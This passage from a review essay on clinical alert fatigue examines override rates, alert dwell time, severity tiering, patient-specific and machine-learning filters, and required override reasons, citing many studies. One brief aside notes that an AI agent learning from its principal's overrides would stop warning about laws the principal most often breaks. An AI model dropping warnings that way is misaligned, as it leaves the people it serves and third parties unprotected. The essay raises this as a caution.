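| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% | 10% lower for each extra 5 percentage points |

Clinicians with more visits accepted reminders about as often as others, but acceptance fell 30 percent with each extra reminder per visit. Because that drop compounds, three extra reminders per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of its starting level.

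Ancker and colleagues also looked for a decline over time in responses to six new reminders. Responses to only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere later in the season. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

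This is evidence that not every alert becomes less effective with age, but some do. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

We can learn little about time pressure from the workload result because it is based on a yearly total, and a part-time doctor with few visits may be rushed in every one of them. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. A doctor who gets several reminders in one short visit has only a few minutes to deal with them all, so the large effect of reminders per visit could be partly due to lack of time.

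The result on repeats also has more than one possible explanation. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a sign that an alert carried little new information, because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. Their finding is therefore equally consistent with clinicians ignoring irrelevant alerts and with repetition dulling their attention. Overrides may also cause repeats, since a reminder that nobody acts on is more likely to come back. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9 percent of its repeats, compared with 51.9 percent when they had accepted it. Habit could produce that gap, but so could a good reason for overriding that still applied at the next visit.

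The study's evidence on drug alerts is weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. The estimate for repeats was similar to the one for reminders, but too imprecise to be conclusive. Nurse practitioners clearly accepted drug alerts more often than physicians did, at about 4.6 times the rate after adjustment. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology, in which case they would more often learn something new from the same alert.

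Other studies differ on the effect of the number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts by Miller and colleagues (2011), in which the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time was the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides. They also cite a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues (2013), who sent public health messages by email, fax or text. The odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41 percent with each additional message per week. But van der Sijs's 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues found no correlation either.

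The trial deserves the most weight on whether receiving more messages can reduce attention, because the researchers controlled how many messages people received. But it measured whether people remembered public health messages, and a doctor can handle an alert correctly and forget it an hour later.

### How long people look at an alert

An override log doesn't record whether anyone read the alert. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that researchers who judge alerts by their override rates wrongly assume that users read the overridden alerts and found them irrelevant. The paper proposes that overriding becomes a habit, so that seeing an alert triggers users to override it with little conscious thought.

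Researchers can investigate this by measuring *dwell time*, the number of seconds between when an alert appears and when it is dismissed. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced the measure. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a median of 8 seconds for more than 100,000 alerts at an American children's hospital. Staff spent 7 seconds on alerts that came up often and 11 on those that appeared only once.

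Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, found shorter times for 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, excluding drug interaction alerts. The alerts stayed open for a median of 2.4 seconds for inpatients and 3.6 seconds for outpatients. Many were administrative, such as a prompt to enter the patient's weight. Safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, about twice as long as the rest. Clinicians may have given them more thought, but safety alerts were also rarer and more often required a typed reply or a changed order, which itself takes time.

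The Duke figures also count against the simplest version of the workload explanation. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, and the median total time spent on them was 49 seconds a month for inpatient alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient alerts. Even the 5 percent of clinicians who saw the most alerts averaged only 13 minutes a month on them. Elias and colleagues suspect that the interruption is more of a burden than the reading time. An interruption of a few seconds can still matter if it breaks a doctor's concentration.

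Dwell time also falls as people get used to an alert. When Duke introduced a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians spent a median of 10 seconds on it in the first two months. The median dropped to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) tracked one new alert at a hospital campus in Singapore from the day it went live. The alert reminded doctors to consider removing a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time, because of the risk of infection. The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2 percent of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5 percent of all alerts in under three seconds and 13 percent in under one second, which is too short to read the guideline on the screen. The average time a doctor spent on the alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

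To measure habit, the researchers gave each doctor a score that started at zero. Each dismissal moved the score a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to one, and each proper response moved it back towards zero. If the fraction was 5 percent, ten dismissals in a row would raise the score to 0.40. At every rank, from interns to specialists, doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do it quickly.

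The pattern is consistent with habit but doesn't prove that habit caused it, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does. A dismissed alert came back every time the doctor opened the patient's record, until the doctor ordered the catheter's removal or recorded a reason for keeping it. The average patient triggered more than 30 alerts. A patient who needs a catheter on Monday probably still needs it on Tuesday, so a doctor with a good reason for keeping it might dismiss the same alert many times without recording that reason.

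Baysari and colleagues tested the effects of the number of alerts and their relevance separately. They asked 127 university students with no experience of the software to order 60 drugs for fictional patients as quickly as possible. Alerts appeared on 10, 50 or 80 percent of the orders, depending on the group, and either a high or a low share of them was relevant. Every student then ordered the same 20 drugs and saw the same ten alerts. Students from the 10 percent group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each of these alerts, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference.

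This supports repetition over irrelevance as the explanation, at least for reading time. But nobody told the students whether their responses were right, so they had little chance to learn which alerts to trust. The faster readers were also about as accurate, so practice may have taught them where to look. The share of correct responses was 86.7 percent in the group that had seen the fewest alerts, 91.1 percent in the middle group and 86.2 percent in the group that had seen the most.

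All groups did worse when the right response was to cancel the order. The students were 4.5 times more likely to respond correctly when they should have overridden the alert than when they should have cancelled the order. The researchers suggest that overriding was attractive because it completed the task. Doctors have the same incentive, and they rarely learn what happened after an override.

Dwell time is only a rough measure of attention. A doctor may respond sensibly to a familiar alert in two seconds, or leave an unread one open while talking to a patient. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, the emergency department study, recommends eye trackers for this reason.

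### The wrong reader or the wrong moment

For *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) shadowed 46 doctors in 14 specialty teams at a teaching hospital in Sydney. Senior doctors made the prescribing decisions but rarely used the computer. Junior doctors typed in most of the orders, so they received the alerts, which they nearly always ignored and never mentioned to the rest of the team. According to Westbrook and Baysari, the doctors read fewer than 20 percent of the alerts and changed no orders in response.

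The results were very different when junior doctors worked outside normal hours. In *Junior doctors' prescribing work after-hours and the impact of computerized decision support* (2013), Jaensch, Baysari and colleagues shadowed 12 junior doctors at the same hospital for 65 hours in the late afternoon and evening. The doctors read 78 percent of 113 alerts.

A junior doctor on a ward round is recording someone else's decision in front of the person who made it, so she has little reason to read a warning she isn't in a position to act on. This explains the difference better than repetition alone, because if months of exposure had taught junior doctors to ignore alerts automatically, they should have ignored them in the evening too. The samples are small, and the two studies observed different doctors, but the gap between under 20 percent and 78 percent is large.

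The evening study also shows that reading alerts may achieve little. The doctors changed an order after only 6 of the 113 alerts (about 5 percent). Jaensch and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts were often not clinically relevant. Another possible reason is that the junior doctors were reluctant to change the orders, most of which were copied from prescriptions that other doctors had written on paper in the emergency department.

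The timing of a warning can also affect whether people act on it. Bell and colleagues found that prescribers in an English hospital were less likely to act on a reminder to assess a patient's risk of blood clots if it appeared during a ward round. The ward round made no significant difference to whether they acted on reminders to review antibiotics. Interviews suggested this was because staff reviewed drugs during the round but usually did the clot assessments in the afternoon.

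Clinicians may also give an alert more time when they can choose when to open it. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, primary care providers who opened an alert themselves kept it on the screen for a median of 15 seconds even when they did not go on to open the patient's record. That is several times longer than the typical pop-up stayed open at Duke, but the alerts were of different kinds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

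### Does "fatigue" explain overrides or rename them?

If "alert fatigue" just means that clinicians override many alerts, it cannot also explain why they do. Some definitions come close to being circular. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, includes high override rates in its definition of fatigue. Under that definition, a hospital whose staff correctly override bad alerts would have a fatigue problem, even if its doctors read every alert in full.

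Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians, expecting to find a standard measure of alert fatigue. Only one review had an *operational definition*, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue has occurred. That review, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which is a suspected cause of fatigue and doesn't show whether anyone was fatigued. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found a lack of consistent measures across 44 studies of drug interaction alerts.

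Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test for alert fatigue. Researchers would first measure how often clinicians respond *appropriately* to alerts, which includes overriding the bad ones. They would count as fatigue any statistically significant and sustained fall from that baseline, after controlling for other influences on clinicians' responses. Ray and colleagues describe the idea as hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it.

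The proposal avoids the circular reasoning because it no longer counts a correct override as a symptom of fatigue. It would be expensive, since experts would have to review alerts and responses repeatedly over months. It could also miss fatigue that began before the baseline. A doctor who arrives from a hospital with thousands of useless alerts may ignore the new hospital's alerts from her first day, and her record would show no decline.

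None of the studies above meets this test. Ancker and colleagues came closest to following responses over time, but they measured acceptance and could not tell which responses were appropriate. The Duke and Singapore studies recorded a fall in reading time, which doesn't show that good decisions fell too.

The word "fatigue" can also be misleading, because clinicians can give up on a warning system without being tired of it. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on the alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

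There is reasonable evidence that frequent alerts shorten reading time, and the PPV calculation gives clinicians good reason to expect most alerts to be false. The evidence that fatigue causes the harmful overrides is much weaker. Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert, because a person who has stopped reading cannot tell one type from another. In Nanji's outpatient study, doctors overrode formulary alerts about three times as often as duplicate-drug alerts, so they were evidently still telling them apart.

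The remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. If they have stopped reading because there are too many, showing fewer may help. But if they read a particular type of alert and underestimate the danger, the hospital would do better to explain the danger more clearly. Removing alerts in that case could leave doctors with no warning for some patients.

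## Showing fewer and better-targeted alerts

Most attempts to reduce harmful overrides involve showing clinicians fewer, better-chosen alerts. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, 18 covered ways to reduce alert fatigue. Hospitals commonly limited the database to severe or clinically relevant interactions, or used patient data such as laboratory results to decide when a warning applied.

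Hospitals show fewer alerts in the hope that clinicians will pay more attention to those that remain. This is hard to confirm because most studies measure only *acceptance*, the share of alerts after which the clinician drops or changes an order. Acceptance can rise just because a hospital has stopped counting the alerts that people ignored, without any benefit to patients.

### Switching off low-value rules

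The simplest method is to switch off the rules that produce the largest number of useless alerts. A committee counts the alerts and overrides for each rule, then decides whether to keep, reword or delete each one, starting with the most overridden. *Best Practices for Medication Alerts*, guidance from the American Medical Informatics Association, recommends a committee that includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists. It also advises hospitals to limit drug-interaction alerts to severe risks and to suppress them for drugs in the same order set, a bundle of orders that doctors place together.

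The committee can make a difference without reviewing thousands of rules. In a Dutch study, van der Sijs, Mulder and van Gelder found that 20 drug interactions accounted for 76 percent of all overrides of drug-interaction alerts.

Agreeing on which rules to delete is harder. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) showed 18 doctors and 6 pharmacists the screens for 24 drug-interaction alerts, which together made up 72 percent of a Dutch hospital's interaction overrides in one month. They asked whether the hospital could turn each alert off everywhere without endangering patients. The respondents did not unanimously agree to turn off any of the alerts, and the most that agreed on any one alert was 13 of the 24 respondents.

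Most of the respondents wanted to turn some alerts off, but they disagreed about which ones, partly because departments monitor their patients differently. A ward that measures potassium every morning has little use for a potassium warning, but the same warning may be the only safeguard on a ward that doesn't. This is a good reason to switch alerts off by department instead of across a whole hospital.

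Some reasons for switching alerts off were also weak. Respondents often said that an alert was well known, but a doctor who knows about an interaction can still forget that the patient takes the other drug. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites van der Sijs's group for the same concern about turning off alerts for experts, who also make mistakes when distracted.

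Deleting a rule therefore usually removes some true warnings along with the false ones. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Switching the alerts off would spare doctors ten unnecessary warnings for every useful one lost. But the useful ones concerned patients whose doctors had not yet acted, the patients for whom a warning matters most.

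Showing fewer alerts can raise the acceptance rate even as clinicians accept fewer alerts in total. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 studies, includes a hospital that stopped showing interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity. The number of alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and acceptance rose from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. By those figures, clinicians accepted about 404 alerts before the change and about 174 after it.

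That may still have been worthwhile if the lost changes concerned trivial interactions, but an acceptance rate can't show whether it was. Someone would have to check whether the patients who no longer triggered an alert came to harm.

Hospitals also keep poor alerts for institutional reasons. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. Clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve outcomes. An administrator who uses the compliance and safety-response standard has little reason to delete an alert just because everybody overrides it.

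### Tiering alerts by severity

*Tiering* means sorting alerts by severity so that only the most serious ones interrupt the doctor or block the order, as Partners did with its three levels. The least serious warnings appear as a line of text on the ordering screen that the doctor doesn't have to click away.

Severity labels alone make little difference to how often clinicians override alerts. In a study of outpatient prescribing reported by American Medical News (2009), clinicians overrode 89.6 percent of high-severity alerts, 92.7 percent of moderate ones and 92.9 percent of low ones. One likely reason is that the software labelled 143,943 of the 229,663 alerts, or 63 percent, as high severity, so doctors learned little from the label.

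A 2006 study by Shah, Seger and colleagues tested a more selective alert system at 31 primary care practices in the Boston area. According to AHRQ's *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, only critical and high-severity alerts could interrupt clinicians. Of the 18,115 alerts produced in six months, 71 percent appeared without interrupting. Clinicians accepted 67 percent of the 5,182 interruptive alerts, a far higher rate than in earlier studies.

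Clinicians accepted 67 percent of the interruptions, which shows that they will accept most interruptions if the hospital chooses them carefully. But the study had no comparison group, and the denominator leaves out the minor alerts. Accepted interruptions were 19 percent of all the alerts the software produced. Some acceptances may also have been compulsory, because the Partners system did not let prescribers order contraindicated pairs. Shah and colleagues measured acceptance, but not whether fewer patients received dangerous combinations or came to harm.

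*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 inpatient alerts at two academic hospitals from February 2004 to February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the alerts in tiers.

| Alerts | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
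|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The top row is a poor test of tiering because the tiered hospital blocked the most severe combinations, so its prescribers could not override those alerts. The row for moderately severe alerts is more informative because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Those at the tiered hospital accepted them almost three times as often. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the same comparison, suggests that these prescribers were less fatigued because they saw fewer interruptions.

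But the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as how strict their supervision was or how used their doctors were to the software. Paterno and colleagues also measured only responses to alerts, not which drugs the patients then received.

### What happened when the Brigham replaced its own system

The Brigham's switch to Epic's record system in May 2015 was close to the reverse experiment. The hospital replaced interaction rules it had tuned for two decades with a standard commercial set that it barely customised. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) compared the last six months of the old system with the first six months of the new one in the outpatient clinics.

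Under the new system, interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. Prescribers accepted 7.5 percent of medium-severity alerts, down from 29.3 percent, and 8.4 percent of the most severe, down from 100 percent. The old system had blocked the most severe combinations, but the new one let prescribers override those alerts like any other.

If the only problem was that the commercial rules were worse, clinicians should have kept responding as before to the alerts that both systems shared. To test this, Wright and colleagues compared responses to alerts for the same drug pairs. The table shows four pairs whose alerts prescribers could override in both systems.

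| Drug pair | Accepted in the old system | Accepted in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Levofloxacin and warfarin | 71 of 265 (26.8%) | 16 of 161 (9.9%) |

The acceptance rate fell for every pair, but the first two rows call for some caution. The amlodipine alert appeared almost four times as often in the new system, although the hospital's total orders were about the same, and clinicians accepted slightly more of these alerts in total than before. If the new software showed the same warning repeatedly for the same patient, the acceptance rate would fall without any change in prescribing. Wright and colleagues could not explain why the number of alerts for individual pairs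 had changed. The two warfarin rows are more convincing because clinicians accepted a smaller share of those alerts even though they appeared less often.

The switch changed several features at once. The old system displayed an alert as soon as the doctor selected a drug, while the new one did so only when she signed the order, after she had finished most of the work. The old system required a response to each pair, but the new one could display several alerts together and let her override them all with one click. It also made the override reason optional and displayed all three severity levels as interruptions that differed only in colour, icon and label.

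In March 2016, the hospital stopped showing the least severe alerts unless a clinician asked for them. This let Wright and colleagues separate the effect of the number of alerts from the effects of the other changes. Interruptive interaction alerts fell by 50.5 percent. Acceptance rose from 9.1 to 12.7 percent for the most severe alerts and from 6.9 to 9.2 percent for medium ones. Both rates were still far below the old system's 29.3 percent. Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was real but other differences mattered more.

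I would not read this as proof that the number of alerts matters little, since the hospital removed only part of the extra burden.

Clinicians still saw about 28 medication alerts of all types per 100 orders, compared with about 9 under the old system. Doctors who had spent nine months learning to distrust the new alerts might also need longer than six months to start trusting them again.

Wright and colleagues suspect that the loss of tiering contributed most to the fall in acceptance, and they rely on Paterno's results for support. They describe those results as a rise in acceptance after the Brigham's old outpatient system acquired tiers, but Paterno and colleagues compared inpatients at two hospitals over the same year. The case for tiering is therefore weaker than it appears in Wright's paper. Late timing and the one-click override could also explain much of the fall.

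The study did not measure dangerous prescribing or harm, and it counted a doctor who kept both drugs but ordered prompt blood tests as overriding the warning.

### Checking the patient's data first

Severity levels are the same for every patient, but the danger often isn't. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can raise the level of potassium in the blood, and so can potassium supplements. Too much potassium, or *hyperkalaemia*, can disturb the heart's rhythm. A simple rule warns about every patient who takes both, while a patient-specific rule works like this:

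1. The software matches the new order to the drug pair.
2. It looks up the patient's latest potassium result.
3. If the result is abnormal, it shows a stronger alert.
4. If the result is normal, it shows a weaker alert or none.

InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* describes such a system at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana. The hospital also has to decide what the software should do when there is no recent result. The safest default is probably to recommend a test.

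Rules like these can also respond to new results after the doctor has placed the order. In *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice*, the software checked its rules whenever a patient's drugs or lab values changed. It interrupted the doctor only if a rule advised against starting or continuing a drug, or recommended a different dose. Kidney transplant patients take so many drugs that a pop-up for every rule would have overwhelmed their doctors.

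The review of 60 studies describes a hospital that used recent potassium results to set the severity of its alerts. Alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and the share accepted rose from 24.4 to 87.6 percent. The number accepted again fell, from about 356 to about 78. This drop is less worrying because the potassium results gave a medical reason not to show alerts for the other patients. But a normal potassium result before treatment doesn't guarantee a normal one a week later, so someone still has to repeat the test.

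Simply displaying the laboratory value is less effective. The same review covers a randomised trial in primary care by Duke and colleagues, in which alerts showed the patient's potassium level. Doctors accepted only 16.4 percent of alerts across the trial, and fewer when the displayed potassium was low. That may have been sensible, since a low result makes hyperkalaemia less likely. Duke and colleagues also suggested that many patients with high potassium were already on dialysis and under close monitoring.

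An AI agent could use a similar check before it gives a legal warning. For example, it could look for a warrant in the case file before telling a police supervisor that a phone search needs one.

The review's other effect sizes are harder to use. In one study of 50,788 interaction alerts, a higher severity level was associated with 1.74 times the odds of acceptance, and a more visible display with 4.75 times. This suggests that design matters at least as much as severity, but the study was retrospective and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Of the 35 factors with a measurable effect on acceptance, researchers had studied 22 only once and had tested only 12 by changing something and observing the result.

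One of those tests suggests that acceptance rates can overstate the benefit of better alerts. A hospital changed the tiers, display and timing of its interaction checks together, and added patient data to the rules. Acceptance at the moment of prescribing rose fourfold (relative risk 4.02), but the improvement in the drugs that patients received was only 16 percent (relative risk 1.16). Pharmacists or later decisions may already have prevented many of the combinations that doctors initially approved.

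### The Dutch intensive care trial

The best evidence that targeted alerts change treatment comes from a trial in nine intensive care units in the Netherlands. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues set out the plan for the trial in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, and *The Lancet* published the results in 2024. Potential drug interactions are so common in intensive care that software warning about all of them would constantly interrupt doctors, often about risks that the unit already monitors.

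The researchers therefore limited the alerts to combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. They tested the change with a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every unit starts with its usual arrangements and switches to the new ones at a different time, in random order. Comparing units that have switched with those that haven't helps researchers separate the effect of the alerts from any general improvement over the year.

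The trial included 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations under the usual arrangements and 26.2 with the tailored alerts. This 26 percent difference shrank to 12 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 18) after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients.

This is stronger evidence than a rise in acceptance because the researchers counted the drugs that patients received, so a doctor could not improve the result by clicking "accept" and then ordering the same combination again. However, the primary outcome was dangerous co-prescribing, not injury, and some high-risk combinations are safe with careful monitoring.

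The trial also doesn't isolate the benefit of showing fewer alerts, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. The trial compared tailored alerts with the existing ones in those five units, but with no alerts in the other four. The overall 12 percent combines the two comparisons.

Other hospitals can still use the results. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers published one list of combinations that should trigger an alert in intensive care and another of combinations that need none. The lists avoid some of the disagreement that van der Sijs and colleagues found because they apply to one kind of department, so surgeons and cardiologists don't have to agree on them.

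### Machine-learning filters

Drawing up lists by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the selection with machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. A common approach is to predict how clinicians will respond:

1. Researchers collect past alerts, with details of the patient, the drug and the clinician, and label each alert "accepted" or "overridden".
2. They train a model on some of the alerts and test it on the rest.
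3. For each new alert, the model estimates the probability of an override.
4. The hospital hides alerts above a chosen probability, or sends the rules behind them to a committee for review.

*AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2024) describes a model that was trained on two years of users' responses to alerts and accurately predicted when users would dismiss particular alerts. Few such models were being used in patient care by then. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of machine learning and related methods in hospitals. Only two of the systems were in use, and nobody had tested any of the ten at an outside hospital.

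#### The trap in learning from overrides

A model trained to predict overrides learns which alerts clinicians ignored, whether or not they were right to ignore them. At the rates in Nanji's inpatient study, clinicians would override roughly 733 of every 1,000 alerts, and 293 of those overrides would be mistakes. A model that predicted overrides perfectly would hide all 733 alerts. The hospital could then report a 100 percent acceptance rate because clinicians would accept every alert they saw, but they would never see the 293 warnings they should have heeded.

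If clinicians would have ignored those 293 warnings anyway, hiding them saves everyone time and changes no prescriptions in the short run. But real models are imperfect and also hide some alerts that clinicians would have heeded.

Hiding the alerts also makes the mistakes harder to correct. In Nanji's study, nearly all overrides of kidney-function suggestions were mistakes. A hospital that knew this could explain the danger better or rewrite the message. A filter would instead remove the suggestions, even for a new doctor who might have followed them. Because doctors can't respond to alerts they never see, the hospital could not learn from later data that the model was wrong.

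The same problem would be more serious for legal warnings, because an AI agent that learned from its principal's overrides would stop warning about the laws the principal most often chose to break.

#### Other ways to train and judge a filter

Researchers can avoid this problem by labeling alerts by something other than the clinician's response. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), two pharmacists independently judged whether each alert had fired correctly, was clinically relevant and was useful, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The study also tested the system at outside hospitals. However, expert review is expensive, and it can preserve local habits because the pharmacists judged relevance partly by each hospital's routine practice.

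Patient records sometimes provide an easier way to label false alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for evidence that a patient has already tolerated the drug, which is a medical reason to doubt the allergy warning whether or not the doctor overrode it.

Some systems look for unusual prescriptions instead of filtering existing alerts. MedAware, a commercial product, flags things like outlying doses and drugs that don't match the patient's diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) cites an earlier study in which MedAware raised alerts at a rate of only 0.4 percent, and doctors changed the prescription after 43 percent of them. Such a system can miss mistakes that most doctors make, because those mistakes don't look unusual.

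The same 2025 paper reports a test of a newer version of Taiwan's MedGuard. The system raised alerts on 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55 percent of them. Every accepted alert led to a change, a clear improvement on the earlier study, where doctors usually accepted the alert and prescribed the drug anyway. But adding a missing diagnosis to the record counted as a change, so an accepted alert may have changed the record but not the treatment. The study had no control group.

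*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports more striking results for MedAware at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes, though the latter figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, MedAware caused only about a twelfth as many changes in total, and the hospital would need to know whether the older system's additional changes had protected any patients.

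Assuming that one system can replace the other would be risky. In a study at two Boston medical centres, described in the same paper, the existing software would not have generated 68.2 percent of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. The two systems largely detected different problems, so a hospital that replaced its rules with the new model would see far fewer alerts but could lose warnings that the model was not designed to give.

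## What required override reasons record

Even a hospital that shows only well-chosen alerts has to decide what clinicians must do to override one. Many ask for a reason, as Partners did. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list four common purposes:

- to document that the prescriber knew of the danger, in case a patient comes to harm or sues
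- to inform the pharmacist, who may then not need to phone about the order
- to influence the prescriber, who has to justify the override
- to show the hospital which alerts need improving

Requiring prescribers to give a reason can influence them only if it changes some of their decisions. For the other purposes, whether the reason is true matters more.

### Does having to give a reason change the decision?

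The best evidence comes from *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). The trial covered orders for warfarin together with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, which add to the risk of bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts and followed them from August 2006 to December 2007. The control group saw the commercial ordering system's passive warning, and the other group saw a customised alert that required a response.

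According to Syfrah (2009), a website that summarises registered trials, the clinicians were resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It also says the researchers expected that having to pause and enter a specific "reason for override" would make clinicians significantly less likely to prescribe the two drugs together.

Requiring a response to the alert did not detectably reduce inappropriate orders. Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug that had triggered the alert, to 114 of 464 alerts that required a response (25 percent) and 154 of 560 passive alerts (28 percent). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the required response, but chance could easily explain the difference (confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16).

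The interval includes a modest benefit. Clinicians reordered the drug after 72.5 percent of the passive alerts. Requiring a response would lower that rate to about 65 percent at the favourable end of the interval and raise it to about 85 percent at the unfavourable end. A large deterrent effect is therefore unlikely, at least for this alert.

Clinicians probably had not grown tired of this particular warning either. The two groups received 1,024 of these alerts in more than 16 months, or about one for every two clinicians.

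The trial covered only one drug combination, and the new alert changed the format as well as requiring a response. Both groups saw a warning, so the result shows only that requiring a response added little to a passive warning, not that warnings are useless. The effect might be different if colleagues could read the reasons, or if the alert were closer to a hard stop, which Strom's group tested in a separate trial.

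Data from other hospitals also show no sign of a large effect. Wright and colleagues collected figures on 3.1 million interaction alerts shown in 2016 at ten American hospitals and health systems. Two sites required a reason for every override, and the other eight made it optional. Clinicians overrode 92.7 percent of alerts where a reason was required and 89.6 percent where it was optional. The sites used different software and rules, so this comparison is much weaker than the trial's.

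### What a menu of reasons does

Requiring a reason may have little effect because the requirement is so easy to satisfy. At six Veterans Affairs medical centres, prescribers had to type a reason to override an interaction alert that the system classed as critical. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides there, mostly from July 2003 to June 2004. Prescribers gave no reason for 53 percent of the critical alerts, probably because the software accepted the space bar or the enter key as an answer.

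Two researchers assessed whether each reason would help a pharmacist who had to approve the order. A reason had to show that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had done something to reduce the risk. Only 20 percent of the critical overrides met that standard. Reasons in the category "prescriber aware of interaction" did not meet it, because the pharmacist would still have had to call the prescriber to find out whether the patient was safe.

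The software prompted for one comment per prescribing session and attached it to every alert in that session, so some reasons recorded for one drug pair may have been written about another.

A menu of ready-made reasons prevents blank and meaningless answers. But it also lets the prescriber enter an acceptable justification with one click, without having to think of one. The hospital or its software vendor wrote the sentence that goes into her patient's record.

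Prescribers seem to choose more suitable reasons from a good list, though a suitable reason can still be untrue. In a simulation with 20 prescribers, replacing free text with a list significantly increased the number of clinically appropriate reasons. Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues studied a hospital's customised lists in *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) reports an improvement of about 12 percent from customised lists.

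Many hospitals offer poor lists of override reasons. The ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied offered between 3 and 100 reasons each and 177 in total, half of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. For example, a prescriber could override an interaction alert by stating that the patient was not pregnant, because many sites used the same list for every type of medication alert. Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, in about 4 percent of the overrides with a coded reason. That figure doesn't include careless clicks on relevant reasons, which look the same in the log as careful ones.

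The options offered also affect what the hospital learns. The table compares the reasons recorded in three places. The Boston column covers the 496 overrides that Slight and colleagues sampled at Partners, and the Medina column covers all 6,551 overrides in the 2020 study by Alanazi and colleagues. The last column includes only overrides with a coded reason.

| Reason | Boston primary care | Hospital in Medina | Ten American sites |
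|---|---|---|---|
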